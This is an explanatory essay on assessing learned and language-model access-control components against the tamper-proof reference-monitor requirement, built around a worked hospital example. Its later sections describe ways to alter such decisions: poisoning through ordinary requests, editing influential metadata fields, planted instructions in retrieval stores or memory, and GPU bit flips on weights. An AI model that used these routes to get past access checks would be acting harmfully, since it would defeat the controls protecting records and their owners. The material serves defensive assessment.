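# Assessing learned components against the tamper-proof requirement of access control

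## What an access control mechanism is and why it must be tamper-proof

Access control is the part of computer security that decides who may do what in a system, such as which clerk may open a file or which program may write to a database. Every request goes through a check, which grants or denies it. Since 1972, security engineers have held that nobody without authority should be able to alter the check. They call a check with this property tamper-proof.

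For most of that time, the check was ordinary software applying written rules, which stayed the same until somebody deliberately changed it. Designers can now hand part of the decision to a trained model. *On the Prospect of using Cognitive Systems to Enforce Data Access Control* (Duarte, Regateiro and colleagues, 2017) raised this possibility because fixed rules cope badly with changing needs. Some trained models keep changing while in use, partly in response to the people whose access they control. To judge whether such a system still meets the requirement, an assessor first has to know what the requirement is and what threat it was meant to counter.

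### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

A subject is a user or program that asks for access. An object is whatever the subject wants to reach: a file, a record, a printer, a stretch of memory. A program can be both, since one program may start or stop another. The usual way to write down all the permissions in a system is an access matrix, which has a row for each subject and a column for each object. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, in *Access Control*, a survey chapter from 2001, credit the idea to Butler Lampson and give a small example:

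| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | Program 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | own, read, write | read, write | | execute |
| Bob | read | | read, write | |
| Carl | | read | | read, execute |

If Bob asks to write to File 1, the system looks in Bob's row under File 1, finds only "read", and refuses. Real matrices are enormous and mostly empty, so systems store them in pieces. Most modern operating systems attach an access control list to each object, which records who may do what with it.

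The matrix changes all the time for legitimate reasons. For example, Ann may be able to let Carl read File 1 because she owns it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formalized the matrix and reduced all such changes to six basic operations (adding or removing a subject, an object or a privilege). They then asked whether a given subject could ever acquire a given right through any sequence of permitted commands. No procedure can answer that question for every system, though it can be answered in restricted cases, such as systems with finite numbers of subjects and objects. An assessor who has read today's matrix therefore cannot always tell what a later one will allow, even in a system with no learned components.

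That difficulty concerns the policy, the rules that define which accesses are allowed. The mechanism is the hardware and software that apply those rules, and it may be working perfectly however the rules change. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati put a formal model between the two, so that a designer can prove the model secure and then show separately that the mechanism implements it. They also find the split practical because a mechanism built around one policy needs replacing whenever the policy changes.

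The split helps an assessor classify changes. An administrator (someone authorised to change the policy or the mechanism) who gives Carl a new permission changes only the policy. An intruder who rewrites the code that looks up the matrix changes the mechanism, although every entry in the matrix still looks right. An intruder's edit to the stored matrix is harder to classify because it changes no code, and later standards needed wording to cover it.

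### The malicious user and Anderson's three requirements

The tamper-proof requirement comes from a study that James P. Anderson's company carried out for the US Air Force in 1972, with a panel of ten specialists. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and no system on the market could reliably keep them apart. Most defences of the time were meant to keep outsiders out, using locked rooms, vetted staff and encrypted lines. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) focuses on an attacker those defences had already let in. This "malicious user" has a legitimate account and runs programs that attack the operating system, which is supposed to limit what the user can do.

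The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), describes how such an attack might go. The user looks for a flaw that gives supervisory control of the machine, then adds to the operating system or replaces parts of it. Another target is the file that lists the authorised users, often with their passwords. A user who cannot write programs is less of a threat, but can still probe the system with odd commands, nonsense parameters and unexpected interruptions. This weaker attacker, who can do little except send requests, deserves more attention than usual when a mechanism learns from the requests it receives.

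Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the idea that every access by a program or user is checked against a list of what is authorised. The report's term for the hardware and software that do the checking is "reference validation mechanism", which is what "mechanism" means here. Anderson set three design requirements for it:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

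The first volume treats the need for a tamper-proof mechanism as obvious, because tampering destroys the mechanism's validity and any hope of security that depends on it. The second volume gives a more specific reason: if anyone can alter the mechanism, by program or by hand, its integrity is not guaranteed and, in Anderson's words, "no security certification of such a system could be derived". This argument is as much about evidence as about attack, since a certificate describes the mechanism that somebody examined. If the mechanism may have changed since then, the certificate may no longer describe it, whether or not an attacker has done any harm.

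The other two requirements support the tamper-proof requirement. If a designer exempts some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. The mechanism must be small enough for an assessor to establish that it works correctly in all cases, because the system's security depends on it. Without that analysis, nobody could show that the mechanism resists tampering.

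Anderson applied the three requirements to the Honeywell 635 and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, a simple form of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data on a device, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system would not have qualified as the mechanism either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. As evidence that the system was not tamper-proof, Anderson cited only the number of security exercises in which testers had broken in.

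Anderson did not think break-in exercises of this kind could certify a system. Every known team had so far got in, but if one had failed, the only fair conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown. The reference monitor also has limits. It assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that physical security and communications are sound, and that the hardware works. It does not protect against a builder who leaves a trap door (a hidden way round the controls) in the software, so Anderson wanted cleared staff to write the security functions in a controlled environment.

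### How the wording has changed since 1972

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), known as the Orange Book, graded computer systems from D, for those that failed the requirements of every higher class, up to A1. Its central term is the trusted computing base, meaning all the parts of a system whose failure or alteration would break the system's security policy. From class C1 upward, the lowest class above D, the trusted computing base had to run in its own protected domain, safe from outside interference or tampering, for instance "by modification of its code or data structures".

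The words "data structures" mean that an intruder who changes the permissions stored in the matrix, but not the program, has tampered with the trusted computing base. These words are also important for a trained model, because nearly everything that determines its output is stored as data.

The Orange Book also made authorisation part of the definition. One of its six fundamental requirements is continuous protection against "tampering and/or unauthorized changes" throughout the system's life. Authorised changes were evidently acceptable, provided that evaluators re-examined the system whenever a change could affect the integrity of the protection mechanisms (the higher classes added configuration management, a discipline for recording and controlling changes). According to the glossary, correct enforcement depends on the mechanisms inside the trusted computing base and on administrative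 staff correctly entering parameters such as a user's clearance. The glossary does not list anything entered by ordinary users, so a mechanism that adjusts itself to users' requests has a dependence that the 1985 definition did not allow for.

The Orange Book was more lenient than Anderson about size. Many commercial systems had no small, separate security core, and the Department of Defense wanted to grade those too, so it asked for a trusted computing base "of sufficiently simple organization and complexity" to permit complete analysis and tests. The Department conceded that confidence falls as the amount of code grows, and it limited systems with security added as an afterthought to the lower classes. An assessor of a large model faces the same problem with size, though on a different scale.

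In their 2001 survey chapter, Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati state that nobody should be able to alter the mechanism, or at least that "it should not be possible for alterations to go undetected". Under the strict version, an assessor needs grounds for believing that no unauthorised person can make a change, while under the weaker one it is enough that someone would notice, for example by comparing the running mechanism with an approved copy. The weaker version is much easier to meet, but the mechanism may grant access wrongly before anyone discovers the alteration. It also requires an approved copy that stays valid long enough to compare against, which is difficult to provide for a mechanism that changes every day.

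Current US government guidance repeats Anderson's formula almost word for word. Control AC-25, "Reference Monitor", in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sets all three of Anderson's conditions: nobody can tamper with the monitor, every access goes through it, and it is "small enough to be subject to analysis and testing" (text reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*). NIST's latest release of the catalogue, in August 2025, left AC-25 unchanged. According to the guidance accompanying AC-25, the tamper-proof property prevents determined adversaries from "compromising the functioning" of the mechanism. Taken literally, this is broader than the Orange Book's example, since an adversary might compromise how a mechanism functions without directly modifying any code or data.

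The requirement is current but not universal. NIST groups its controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact, and CSF Tools shows AC-25 in none of them, so an organisation has to choose it. Guidance on AI does not yet fill the gap. NIST is developing sets of controls for AI systems (*SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*). A draft outline from NIST (2026) starts from the moderate baseline and lists several dozen further controls for models that make predictions. AC-25 is not among them, although NIST states that the list is incomplete. For now, an assessor should probably not assume that a system built to the standard baselines was designed to be tamper-proof in Anderson's sense.

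### Models that stay fixed and models that keep learning

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a set of stored numbers, its weights. In the simplest kind, the program describes each request by numbers x₁, x₂ and so on (say, 1 if the user works on the patient's ward and 0 otherwise), multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A score above some threshold means "grant". Large neural networks can have billions of weights in many layers, but their weights also determine the output.

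Training sets a model's weights from examples, each of which typically pairs a request with the answer the model should have given. The training program measures the model's error on the examples, works out which way to change each weight to reduce that error, and moves the weight a small step that way. It repeats this many times. Fine-tuning applies the same process to a model that already has useful weights, usually with fewer, more specialised examples. In both cases, whoever supplies examples has some influence over the model's later decisions.

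Whether a model keeps changing after training makes the largest difference to an assessor. If the model is fixed, the weights in use remain the ones somebody tested, and a file comparison can confirm this. Under continuous learning, the operator keeps updating the model with data produced by its use. The practice is common enough that both worked examples in the NIST outline include it. One model predicts machine failures and is updated according to the maintenance actually needed, and the other screens job applicants and is updated after interviews and hires. Neither controls access, but a model that did could be updated in the same way. Each update would replace the weights the assessor examined, and so change part of the mechanism.

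The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A hospital's records service receives 1,000,000 access requests a day from doctors, nurses, clerks and other programs. A learned decision component, meaning a trained model whose output grants, denies or scores access requests, helps to decide each one. Every night the service retrains the component on that day's requests, and it starts using the new weights in the morning. Everyone who requested a record on Monday, including anyone with no legitimate reason to ask, therefore helps to shape the weights used on Tuesday, even though no intruder has touched the code and an administrator approved the nightly schedule.

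## What counts as tampering when the mechanism learns

It is not obvious that anyone at the hospital has tampered with anything. Duarte and colleagues thought that a mechanism that keeps learning might fail the tamper-proof requirement even so. Their one paragraph on the point does not define tampering, so an assessor cannot apply their argument as it stands.

### The argument and the case it was meant to qualify

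Duarte and colleagues used "cognitive system" to mean a system that learns continuously from a large body of data, which they called the corpus, and builds and refines an internal model of its field. It answers a question with several candidate answers, each with a score and supporting evidence, and a human operator chooses among them. Their main example was Watson, which IBM developed to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They did not design or test such a system for access control. Continuous learning is the part that bears on tampering, and a much simpler model, such as one that only scores requests, can also learn continuously.

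The case for using a learned component starts with the weaknesses of fixed rules. A role-based system, which grants permissions according to a user's job, has no good way to decide when an input is missing. It also won't notice someone combining permitted queries to work out a fact they should not know. Risk-based schemes are more flexible. In Risk-Adaptable Access Control, for example, an urgent operational need can outweigh the security risk of a request, but somebody has to estimate how trustworthy the user is, how well protected the machines are and how serious the current threat is. Doing this by hand may be too slow and expensive. A cognitive system could make the estimates from personal records, past decisions and published reports of attacks, and keep them up to date.

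Duarte and colleagues assess cognitive systems against the properties that Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati require of an access control mechanism, beginning with tamper-proof. They point out that a cognitive system changes all the time, so in the worst case it "can tamper itself". They also worry about the corpus, which directly shapes the system's behaviour. An untrusted source could subtly alter the system by feeding it malicious data over a long period, and such an attack would be hard to notice or prevent. Security researchers call this poisoning, and an assessor can measure how far it shifts decisions.

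Duarte and colleagues suggest judging users partly by their public online information, such as their interests and the places they have visited lately, and updating the system's picture of each user with every interaction. The proposed benefits come from this approach, but so does the weakness, because users write much of the public information themselves.

### Objections to calling it tampering

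Administrators have always edited permissions, and nobody calls that tampering, even though adding a line to a list can change the mechanism's decisions. By the same reasoning, an approved training program that changes those decisions by adjusting a weight is arguably not tampering either.

The comparison fails because the hospital's administrator knew less about the effects of the change than an owner who shares a file does. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati write out the command for sharing a file: if this user owns this file, enter this right in this cell of the matrix. Only that cell changes, so whoever gives Carl read access to File 1 knows in advance which decision will change. The hospital's administrator approved a procedure whose results depend on requests that nobody had yet made, and no one worked out which decisions it would change.

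*Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, sets a stricter standard. It counts the stored permissions as part of what must be tamper-proof. A system therefore fails if ordinary users can pass on access to their own files, because a malicious program running on a user's behalf could give that access away. Only trusted administrators, using trusted software, may change permissions in a system that meets this standard. The chapter acknowledges that commonly used operating systems don't meet it. An assessor can probably apply a looser standard and accept a user's change if the written policy provides for it, as it does when owners may share their files. But no ordinary policy provides for a nurse's daily requests changing a colleague's access.

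Another objection is that "self-tampering" is a confused term, because tampering requires someone who lacks authority. NIST's glossary supports this by defining tampering as an "intentional but unauthorized act" with certain results. A scheduled training run is authorised, and it would be odd to say it has intentions.

The complaint about the word is right, but most of the problem remains. The results NIST lists for tampering include modification of a system's "intended behavior, or data", so a clerk who makes requests in order to shift the weights is tampering even without opening a system file. An assessor also cannot recover intent from a training log. One clerk may open a neighbour's record out of curiosity and another may do it to train the model to treat such requests as normal, and both will leave identical entries.

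An older definition of tamper-proof does not depend on intent. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE study for the US Air Force, is the source of what security engineers call the Biba model, after Kenneth Biba. The study treats a mechanism as tamper-proof if nobody can modify it, accidentally or maliciously, in a way that makes it function differently from its specification. The threats it lists include false data from outside and self-modifying code, such as a program that overwrites its own instructions because of a badly initialised pointer. MITRE left such internal threats to program verification, reasoning that access controls generally cannot stop them. Under this definition, an assessor checks whether the system still does what somebody specified and does not have to settle whether a system can tamper with itself.

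A harder objection to answer is that some respectable policies depend on what subjects have done. Brewer and Nash formalised one in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), which stops financial analysts from advising competing companies. The firm keeps one dataset for each company and groups competitors into conflict-of-interest classes. An analyst may open any company's files first. After that, the system grants a file only if it belongs to a company whose files she has already opened, or to a class in which she has opened nothing. If she starts with Oil Company A's files, she may go on to Bank A's but not to Oil Company B's. If she had started with Oil Company B, the system would refuse her Oil Company A's files instead.

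Here two histories of subject behaviour lead to different decisions, but nobody would call this tampering. The history sits in a table of who has opened what, so anyone can work out the decision from the entries. An analyst's history also affects only her own access, and can only reduce it, because each file she opens adds a condition that her later requests must meet. No sequence of requests can reverse a refusal or give a colleague access to a file. Brewer and Nash could therefore prove, for every possible history, that an analyst has access to at most one company in each class.

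Sandhu argued that Brewer and Nash's model is too restrictive for a practical system because it treats users and the programs that act for them as the same thing. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later book chapter, reports that Lin found a major flaw in the original proof in 1989. The limit of one company per class still follows directly from the access rule, provided that companies fall into separate classes. The critics could dispute specific claims because Brewer and Nash had written down both the rule and what it was supposed to guarantee.

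A vendor could correctly argue that, formally, a training program is also a fixed rule and the weights are its table of the past, since the same starting weights, requests and random numbers will give the same result. But no one has stated what this rule guarantees regardless of what subjects do. If a designer proved that no history could give an outsider a patient's record, the model would meet the same standard as the Chinese Wall for that one guarantee. The hospital has no such proof, and its subjects cause changes whose effect no one has specified or approved.

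### A strict test and a relaxed one

For a mechanism that learns, tampering is any change in its future decisions that someone other than an administrator causes and whose effect neither the written policy nor an administrator's approval specifies. This definition is broader than NIST's because it does not require intent. An assessor who prefers to reserve "tampering" for deliberate acts can call the rest "unauthorised changes", much as the Orange Book did, and apply the same tests.

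To state the tests, write each decision as

decision = f(weights, context, request)

The context consists of the facts on which the written policy allows a decision to depend, such as the user's role, the time of day or, for the Chinese Wall, the table of past accesses. At the hospital, with U standing for the training program,

Tuesday's weights = U(Monday's weights, Monday's requests)

so what subjects do on Monday enters Tuesday's decisions through the weights, whatever the policy allows in the context.

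The strict test takes any two histories of subject behaviour, h and h′, in which the administrators did exactly the same things. For every context and every request, the decisions must agree:

f(weights after h, context, request) = f(weights after h′, context, request)

The written policy can still provide for differences, because they pass through the context. This exception needs a limit, because a policy that read "grant whatever the current model grants" would make every change legitimate. A policy should count as specifying an effect only if a person can work out from its text, without running the model, how a subject's act will change a decision.

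The phrase about administrators needs similar care. If administrators install a particular set of weights that they have tested, the same weights will be in place after either history, and the mechanism passes. If they install whatever last night's training produced, the weights can differ between the two histories even though the administrators' act is the same.

A mechanism fails if even one decision differs between two histories. Because nobody can try every history, an assessor who wants to pass a mechanism needs an argument from its design, for instance that nothing subjects do can affect the weights.

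Almost any model that learns usefully from requests will fail the strict test. The relaxed test asks only that the share of differing decisions stay below a stated bound. The assessor takes a replay set (a stored set of access requests), runs it through the weights that each history produces, and calculates

share = requests with different decisions ÷ requests in the replay set

If the replay set resembles the hospital's 1,000,000 daily requests, a bound of 0.1 per cent allows about 1,000 changed decisions a day, all of which could concern one famous patient. Sensitive records therefore need their own bound, possibly zero, and so do refusals that turn into grants. Each new model should also be compared with the last approved one, because a model that changes 0.1 per cent of its decisions every night could differ from it by as much as 3 per cent after thirty nights and still pass every comparison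 with the previous day's version.

### The tests applied to three users

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl work at the hospital, and consider a request from each of them to read the record of a patient on Ann's ward. Ann works days, while Bob and Carl work nights on another ward. In one version of events, Bob is off sick. In the other, he comes to work and opens the records of four patients on his own ward, as his job requires.

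If the hospital uses an access list with only Ann's name on it, the answers are the same in both versions, and would be even if Bob had asked for the record a thousand times. The list passes the strict test, so it also passes the relaxed test with any bound. An administrator could add Carl's name, but the test holds administrators' acts constant.

Now suppose that the hospital uses a small learned model instead:

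score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if the user works on the patient's ward, and x₂ is 1 if the request comes from the night shift. The weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.3, and the system grants any request that scores at least 0.35. Overnight, the training program treats each granted request that drew no complaint as an example whose correct score was 1. For each one, it raises the weight of every feature present by a tenth of the gap between 1 and the actual score. The first of Bob's four requests scores 0.8, a gap of 0.2, so both weights rise by 0.02. After all four, w₁ is 0.559 and w₂ is 0.359.

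| Who asks for the record | Access list, either version | Learned model, Bob off sick | Learned model, Bob at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | grant | 0.500, grant | 0.559, grant |
| Bob | refuse | 0.300, refuse | 0.359, grant |
| Carl | refuse | 0.300, refuse | 0.359, grant |

The model fails the strict test even though Bob has only done his job. Carl has gained access too, without making any requests. Three requests from Bob would have left w₂ at 0.349 and changed no decision, so an assessor who tried only three would have seen nothing wrong.

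On the relaxed test, two of the three decisions differ, which is more than any sensible bound would allow. But if those two decisions were the only ones to change in a replay set of 10,000 requests, the share would be 0.02 per cent, and the model would pass a bound of 0.1 per cent. The result depends heavily on which requests the assessor has stored.

### Noninterference and integrity levels

The strict test is closely related to noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* as a way of stating security policies. One group of users, with a certain set of commands, does not interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does with those commands affects what the second group sees. This holds if removing the first group's uses of those commands from any sequence of commands, then running the rest, leaves the second group's output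 unchanged.

One of Goguen and Meseguer's examples comes very close to the tamper-proof requirement. In it, commands that can change the table of permissions must have an effect only when one designated user, the security officer, issues them. The strict test applies the same condition to a larger set of commands. Their basic model separates commands that change permissions from commands that change ordinary data. At the hospital, a request to read a record can also change later permissions, so the condition has to cover everything Bob does at work.

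Striking out commands is equivalent to comparing two histories, because if every history leads to the same decisions as one in which subjects do nothing, then any two histories agree with each other. Goguen and Meseguer also give a conditional version for policies that let users pass abilities on: a user's command has no effect unless the user already had the ability to issue it or received that ability from someone entitled to pass it on. This corresponds to the strict test's exception for written policy. Their definition has no equivalent of the relaxed test, because it does not allow for a small amount of interference. An assessor who accepts a bound on interference gives up the kind of proof Goguen and Meseguer had in mind, which uses induction over the system's commands.

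MITRE approached the problem through the origin of the data, with a model that gives every subject and object an integrity level. Under the strict integrity policy, a subject may read only objects at its own level or above and modify only objects at its own level or below, so information never flows from a lower level to a higher one. If the weights are at the administrators' level and the staff's requests are at a lower one, the hospital cannot retrain on those requests, because a training program at the higher level may not read them and one at the lower level may not modify the weights.

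MITRE also described looser policies. Under a "low-water mark" policy, the training program may read the requests, but its level then falls to theirs and it can no longer write the weights. The ring policy lets the program read anything and still write the weights, but the program must check what it reads. MITRE recommended strict integrity for users' programs but relied on rings to protect the security kernel (its term for the mechanism), which has to read users' requests to answer them. So reading untrusted input does not by itself disqualify a mechanism. An ordinary kernel can check that the values in a request are valid before it acts on them. Bob's four requests were all valid, so such a check would have let them all into the training data.

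### Why a checksum is not enough

The weaker reading of tamper-proof requires only that alterations be detected. The usual tool for this is a checksum, a short number, computed from a file, that will almost certainly differ if any part of the file changes. It works well for a model with fixed weights, because a different number means that the weights are no longer the approved ones.

The hospital's weights are supposed to change every night, so a new checksum in the morning is no cause for alarm. The checksum would change whether Bob had made one request, which changes no decision, or four, which changes two decisions. An operator who saves each morning's checksum as the new reference will have a record only that training took place.

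Operators can make checksums somewhat more useful by keeping each day's requests and rerunning the training. If training is exactly repeatable and the second run produces the same checksum, nobody swapped the weights by hand. A digital signature on the model adds evidence of who released it. These measures help against an intruder who can reach the file, but not against Bob, whose requests arrived normally and belong in the log.

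MITRE proposed an audit label that comes closer to what an assessor needs, since it records the lowest integrity level of any information that could have influenced an object. But weights trained on everyone's requests would always carry the lowest label. MITRE also warned that auditing gives "no protection, only post facto notification", which would be true even of an alarm that detected every change.

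For a learned mechanism, the weaker reading makes sense only if it refers to decisions. It then requires that any unapproved change in what the mechanism grants be noticed. Checking this means running a replay set of requests through the old and new weights and comparing the answers, as in the relaxed test. The comparison can reveal only changes that affect those requests.

### Mechanisms that were wrong from the start

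Some bad decisions involve no tampering. If the hospital had begun with w₂ at 0.36 and then frozen the weights, Bob and Carl could have read the record from the first day, and the model would have passed the strict test indefinitely. MITRE's idea of integrity has the same limit. It compares a system with a person of integrity, who behaves consistently by some standard, though the standard may be poor. MITRE's model is meant to keep a system working properly after somebody has established that it does.

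An assessor can tell an altered mechanism from one that was always wrong by running the disputed request through the approved weights, with the same context and policy. If the approved version makes the same mistake, the fault was there from the start. If it decides correctly, the weights have changed in a way that matters. The operator must have kept the approved weights for this test, which takes little effort and is worthwhile because restoring them reverses an alteration but does not fix an original fault.

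Original faults are harder to find in a learned component than in a list. Duarte and colleagues point out that with role-based rules, an auditor can review everyone's permissions before anybody requests access. Permissions produced by a probabilistic model are volatile, and its rules may be opaque to a human reader. Old logs are a likely source of original faults. If staff used to open colleagues' records and nobody complained, a model trained on those logs may well grant such requests from its first day. If someone planted requests in the logs, that was tampering, but it happened before the approval, so a comparison with the approved weights will not reveal it. The assessor has to find out who could add to the training data before the approval as well as after it.

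The hospital might say that Bob's and Carl's new access was an original fault too, and the approved design was indeed wrong to treat every grant that drew no complaint as correct. But the mechanism was also altered, because the approved weights refused both requests, the later weights granted them, and nobody had specified the change. Restoring the approved weights without changing the training rule would work only until Bob made four more requests.

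## Listing everything that can change a decision

Bob's four requests changed Carl's access without anyone opening the weights file. An assessor who had looked only at that file and the people allowed to edit it would have missed how this happened. The assessor's first job is therefore to list the write paths, meaning every way someone can change what the mechanism will decide.

### Drawing the boundary of the mechanism

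The assessor starts at the point where the system hands over a record and works backwards. They list everything the program reads before it grants a request, then whatever produced each of those things, and so on. An item belongs on the list if changing it could change the answer to an identical request.

The hospital's model scores a request using the user's ward and shift and its two weights. The ward comes from the personnel system and the shift from the staff rota. The weights come from the training program, which reads the day's requests and any complaints about them. So a personnel officer, a rota clerk and a patient who complains can all affect who reads a record, although they would probably not appear in a description of the access control software.

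Much of this influence is legitimate. If a personnel officer moves Bob to Ann's ward, his access ought to change. The path still belongs on the list, because a mistaken or dishonest entry would change his access too. For each path, the assessor records:

- who can write to it, including programs;
- what authority they have to change decisions;
- how the system protects the path;
- how a change would show.

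Authority needs its own entry because many people, like Bob, can change decisions without having any authority to do so.

Assessors can check their own list against published ones. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, describe what happens if each component fails. They include the audit log, which cannot grant access, but its failure would hide emergency access from review. For systems built on language models, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, also record how long a change lasts. A planted instruction may last for one session, while a corrupted document store stays corrupted until somebody cleans it.

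An assessor who follows these chains may find that the trusted computing base includes a personnel system that was not built to Anderson's standard. It is better to know this before certifying the mechanism.

### What belongs on the list

An assessor of ordinary software would already look for ways to change a decision through code and settings. Settings need as much care as code. If someone lowered the hospital's threshold from 0.35 to 0.30, Bob and Carl would both gain access to the record on Ann's ward without any change to the weights or their checksum.

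Someone with access to the weights can edit them directly, but they usually change through training, which depends on the training records and the labels, the answers that training pushes the model towards. At the hospital, reviewers supply labels when they correct a model's decisions, and patients and colleagues supply them unknowingly when they don't complain about a grant of access. If the operator trains a model once and then freezes it, records and labels can't change it after approval, so the assessor only has to investigate the ones already used. Under continuous learning, new records and labels can still change the model after approval.

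Attributes of users and resources, such as a nurse's ward or a file's sensitivity, often come from systems built for another purpose. The people who maintain those systems may not know that access decisions depend on them.

If the component is a language model, text can also change its decisions. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, may contain the whole policy. The system may fetch passages from a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, and add them to the prompt. A memory holds notes from earlier sessions, including some the model may have written itself.

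Even the required format of the answer can change decisions. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 160 requests, half of them authorised, and varied how the models had to reply. When the prompt asked for a structured review, the small model Qwen3.5-9B approved only 10 to 13 of the 80 authorised requests. In most cases the program processing the replies could not read them and treated them as refusals. When the researchers kept the same model and prompt but forced the output into the right format, the model approved 68 or 69 of the authorised requests. It also approved up to six requests that it should have refused, compared with at most two before.

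Another comparison changed the prompt and the format together. The model then approved thirteen authorised requests it had previously refused, but refused two it had previously approved, one of which was a clinical handoff. An operator who looked only at the total would have seen an improvement. Chance also affects decisions. With the simplest prompt, the same model approved 3, 0 and 14 forbidden requests in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The list should therefore include the prompt, the program that reads the reply and the settings that control random sampling.

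An outside supplier that runs the model can replace it without changing anything in the hospital. Jing and colleagues recorded the exact revision of each model they tested, so their results refer to known versions. A hospital that rents a model should ask for a fixed version and for notice before the supplier changes it. Otherwise the hospital may learn of an update only when the model starts to give different answers on its replay set.

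Weights can also change in memory while the file on disk stays intact. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused faults in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. Flipping a single bit in each of five image-recognition networks cut their accuracy by 56 to 80 per cent. One bit can do this much damage when it is part of a number's exponent. In the 16-bit format they tested, flipping the top bit of the exponent would change the hospital's w₂ from 0.3 to nearly 20,000, and the service would grant every request from the night shift.

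Lin and colleagues assumed that error-correcting memory was off. Nvidia advises users to switch it on, which reduces performance by roughly 10 per cent according to TechSpot. Some cloud services let customers switch it off, so the assessor should check the setting. Two research teams have since used memory faults in Nvidia processors to take control of the whole host machine, as Schneier reported in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. Their attacks needed a particular memory protection to be off, as it is by default. An intruder who controls the host could use most of the other paths on the list.

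A checksum of the stored file would not reveal a fault in memory. Running the replay set on the live machine might.

### Four designs and their write paths

The length of the list depends on what the learned component does. The table compares four designs, assuming the operator has approved the system and stopped training it.

| Design | What subjects can still influence | What the assessor must trace besides code and attributes |
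|---|---|---|
| Rules mined from logs, then fixed | Any attributes they control | The rule file; the logs and mining settings used before approval |
| Neural network that decides directly | Any stored data about them that they control | Weights, threshold, past training records and labels |
| Risk score feeding written rules | Behaviour that the score counts, such as how often they ask | Everything listed for the neural network, plus the written rules |
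| Language model that judges requests | The wording of their requests, and any text the system stores | Weights, prompt, reply format, sampling settings, retrieval store, memory, supplier's version |

Mined rules have the shortest list of things that can change a decision. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes policy mining, in which a program extracts rules or roles from an organisation's existing permissions or access logs. An administrator can read and correct the rules before freezing them, and later requests then don't change them.

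The mining program's settings still need attention. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested programs that rank candidate rules and keep only the highest-ranked. With the two most common ranking methods, all 24 rule sets contained only one kind of rule, because patterns for refusal had many more supporting examples than patterns for a grant. Raising the number of rules kept from 100 to 1,000 did not help. An assessor can catch this fault by reading the rules, which is not possible with a neural network's weights.

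### Deep Learning Based Access Control

*Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the written rules with a neural network. Administrators work hard to design roles, attributes and rules, and still leave some users with too much access and others with too little. The network instead takes metadata as input, which is the information the organisation's systems already store about users and resources. In a conventional system, an administrator might reduce a customer's spending and credit history to a single attribute, "platinum", and write a rule about it. The network uses the spending and credit history directly.

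For each request, a program looks up the metadata of the user and the resource and encodes each value as a string of zeros and ones. The network outputs a probability for every operation, such as reading or writing, and the program compares the probability for the requested operation with a threshold of 0.5. Three versions of the network were built, using the established designs ResNet, DenseNet and Xception.

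The researchers used ten datasets, training on 80 per cent of each and testing on the rest. Two came from Amazon, and the other eight were synthetic, with between 4,500 and 6,000 users each. In the harder synthetic sets, they worked out permissions from all the metadata but left up to five user fields and five resource fields out of the network's input. This imitated organisations where access depends partly on information the model lacks.

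On the balanced datasets, the network generally granted more than 95 per cent of the requests it should have granted, and on most of these datasets it granted fewer than 5 per cent of those it should have denied. Two rule-mining programs made few wrong grants but were much too strict. Rhapsody granted between 20 and 85 per cent of the requests it should have granted, and the other program granted at most 25 per cent. The network did worse on an Amazon dataset in which about 93 per cent of the examples were grants, wrongly granting a high share of the requests it should have denied.

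Even the good results would be worrying in a hospital. If 10,000 of its daily requests should be refused, a system with an error rate of 5 per cent would wrongly grant 500 of them a day, even without any tampering.

Nobi and colleagues ran the experiment that matters most for write paths, though they meant it to explain the network's decisions. They used Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. When the network granted access to a user they called Dave, two of his metadata fields contributed most to the decision. The network had refused another user, Carol, but granted her request after the researchers copied Dave's values for those two fields into her entry.

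They then took all 4,581 refused cases for one operation and replaced their fields, in order of influence, with values from a known grant. Changing one field turned about 5 per cent of the refusals into grants, and changing two turned about a third. The share rose above half as they changed more fields, then fell below 40 per cent at the sixth.

Nobi and colleagues present this as a way for administrators to estimate the effect of changing metadata. Anyone who can edit the influential fields can also grant access. These fields come from systems designed for other purposes, whose owners may never have restricted editing with access control in mind.

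The paper acknowledged that a learned model is harder to administer than a list, because changing the policy means changing the weights. It also acknowledged that slightly altered metadata might fool the network, and that the network may reproduce bias in past decisions. It suggested running the network alongside the ordinary rules rather than replacing them immediately, and perhaps using cases where the rules overruled the network as new training examples. Training on those cases would add a write path, since whoever edits the ordinary rules would also be supplying labels for the network.

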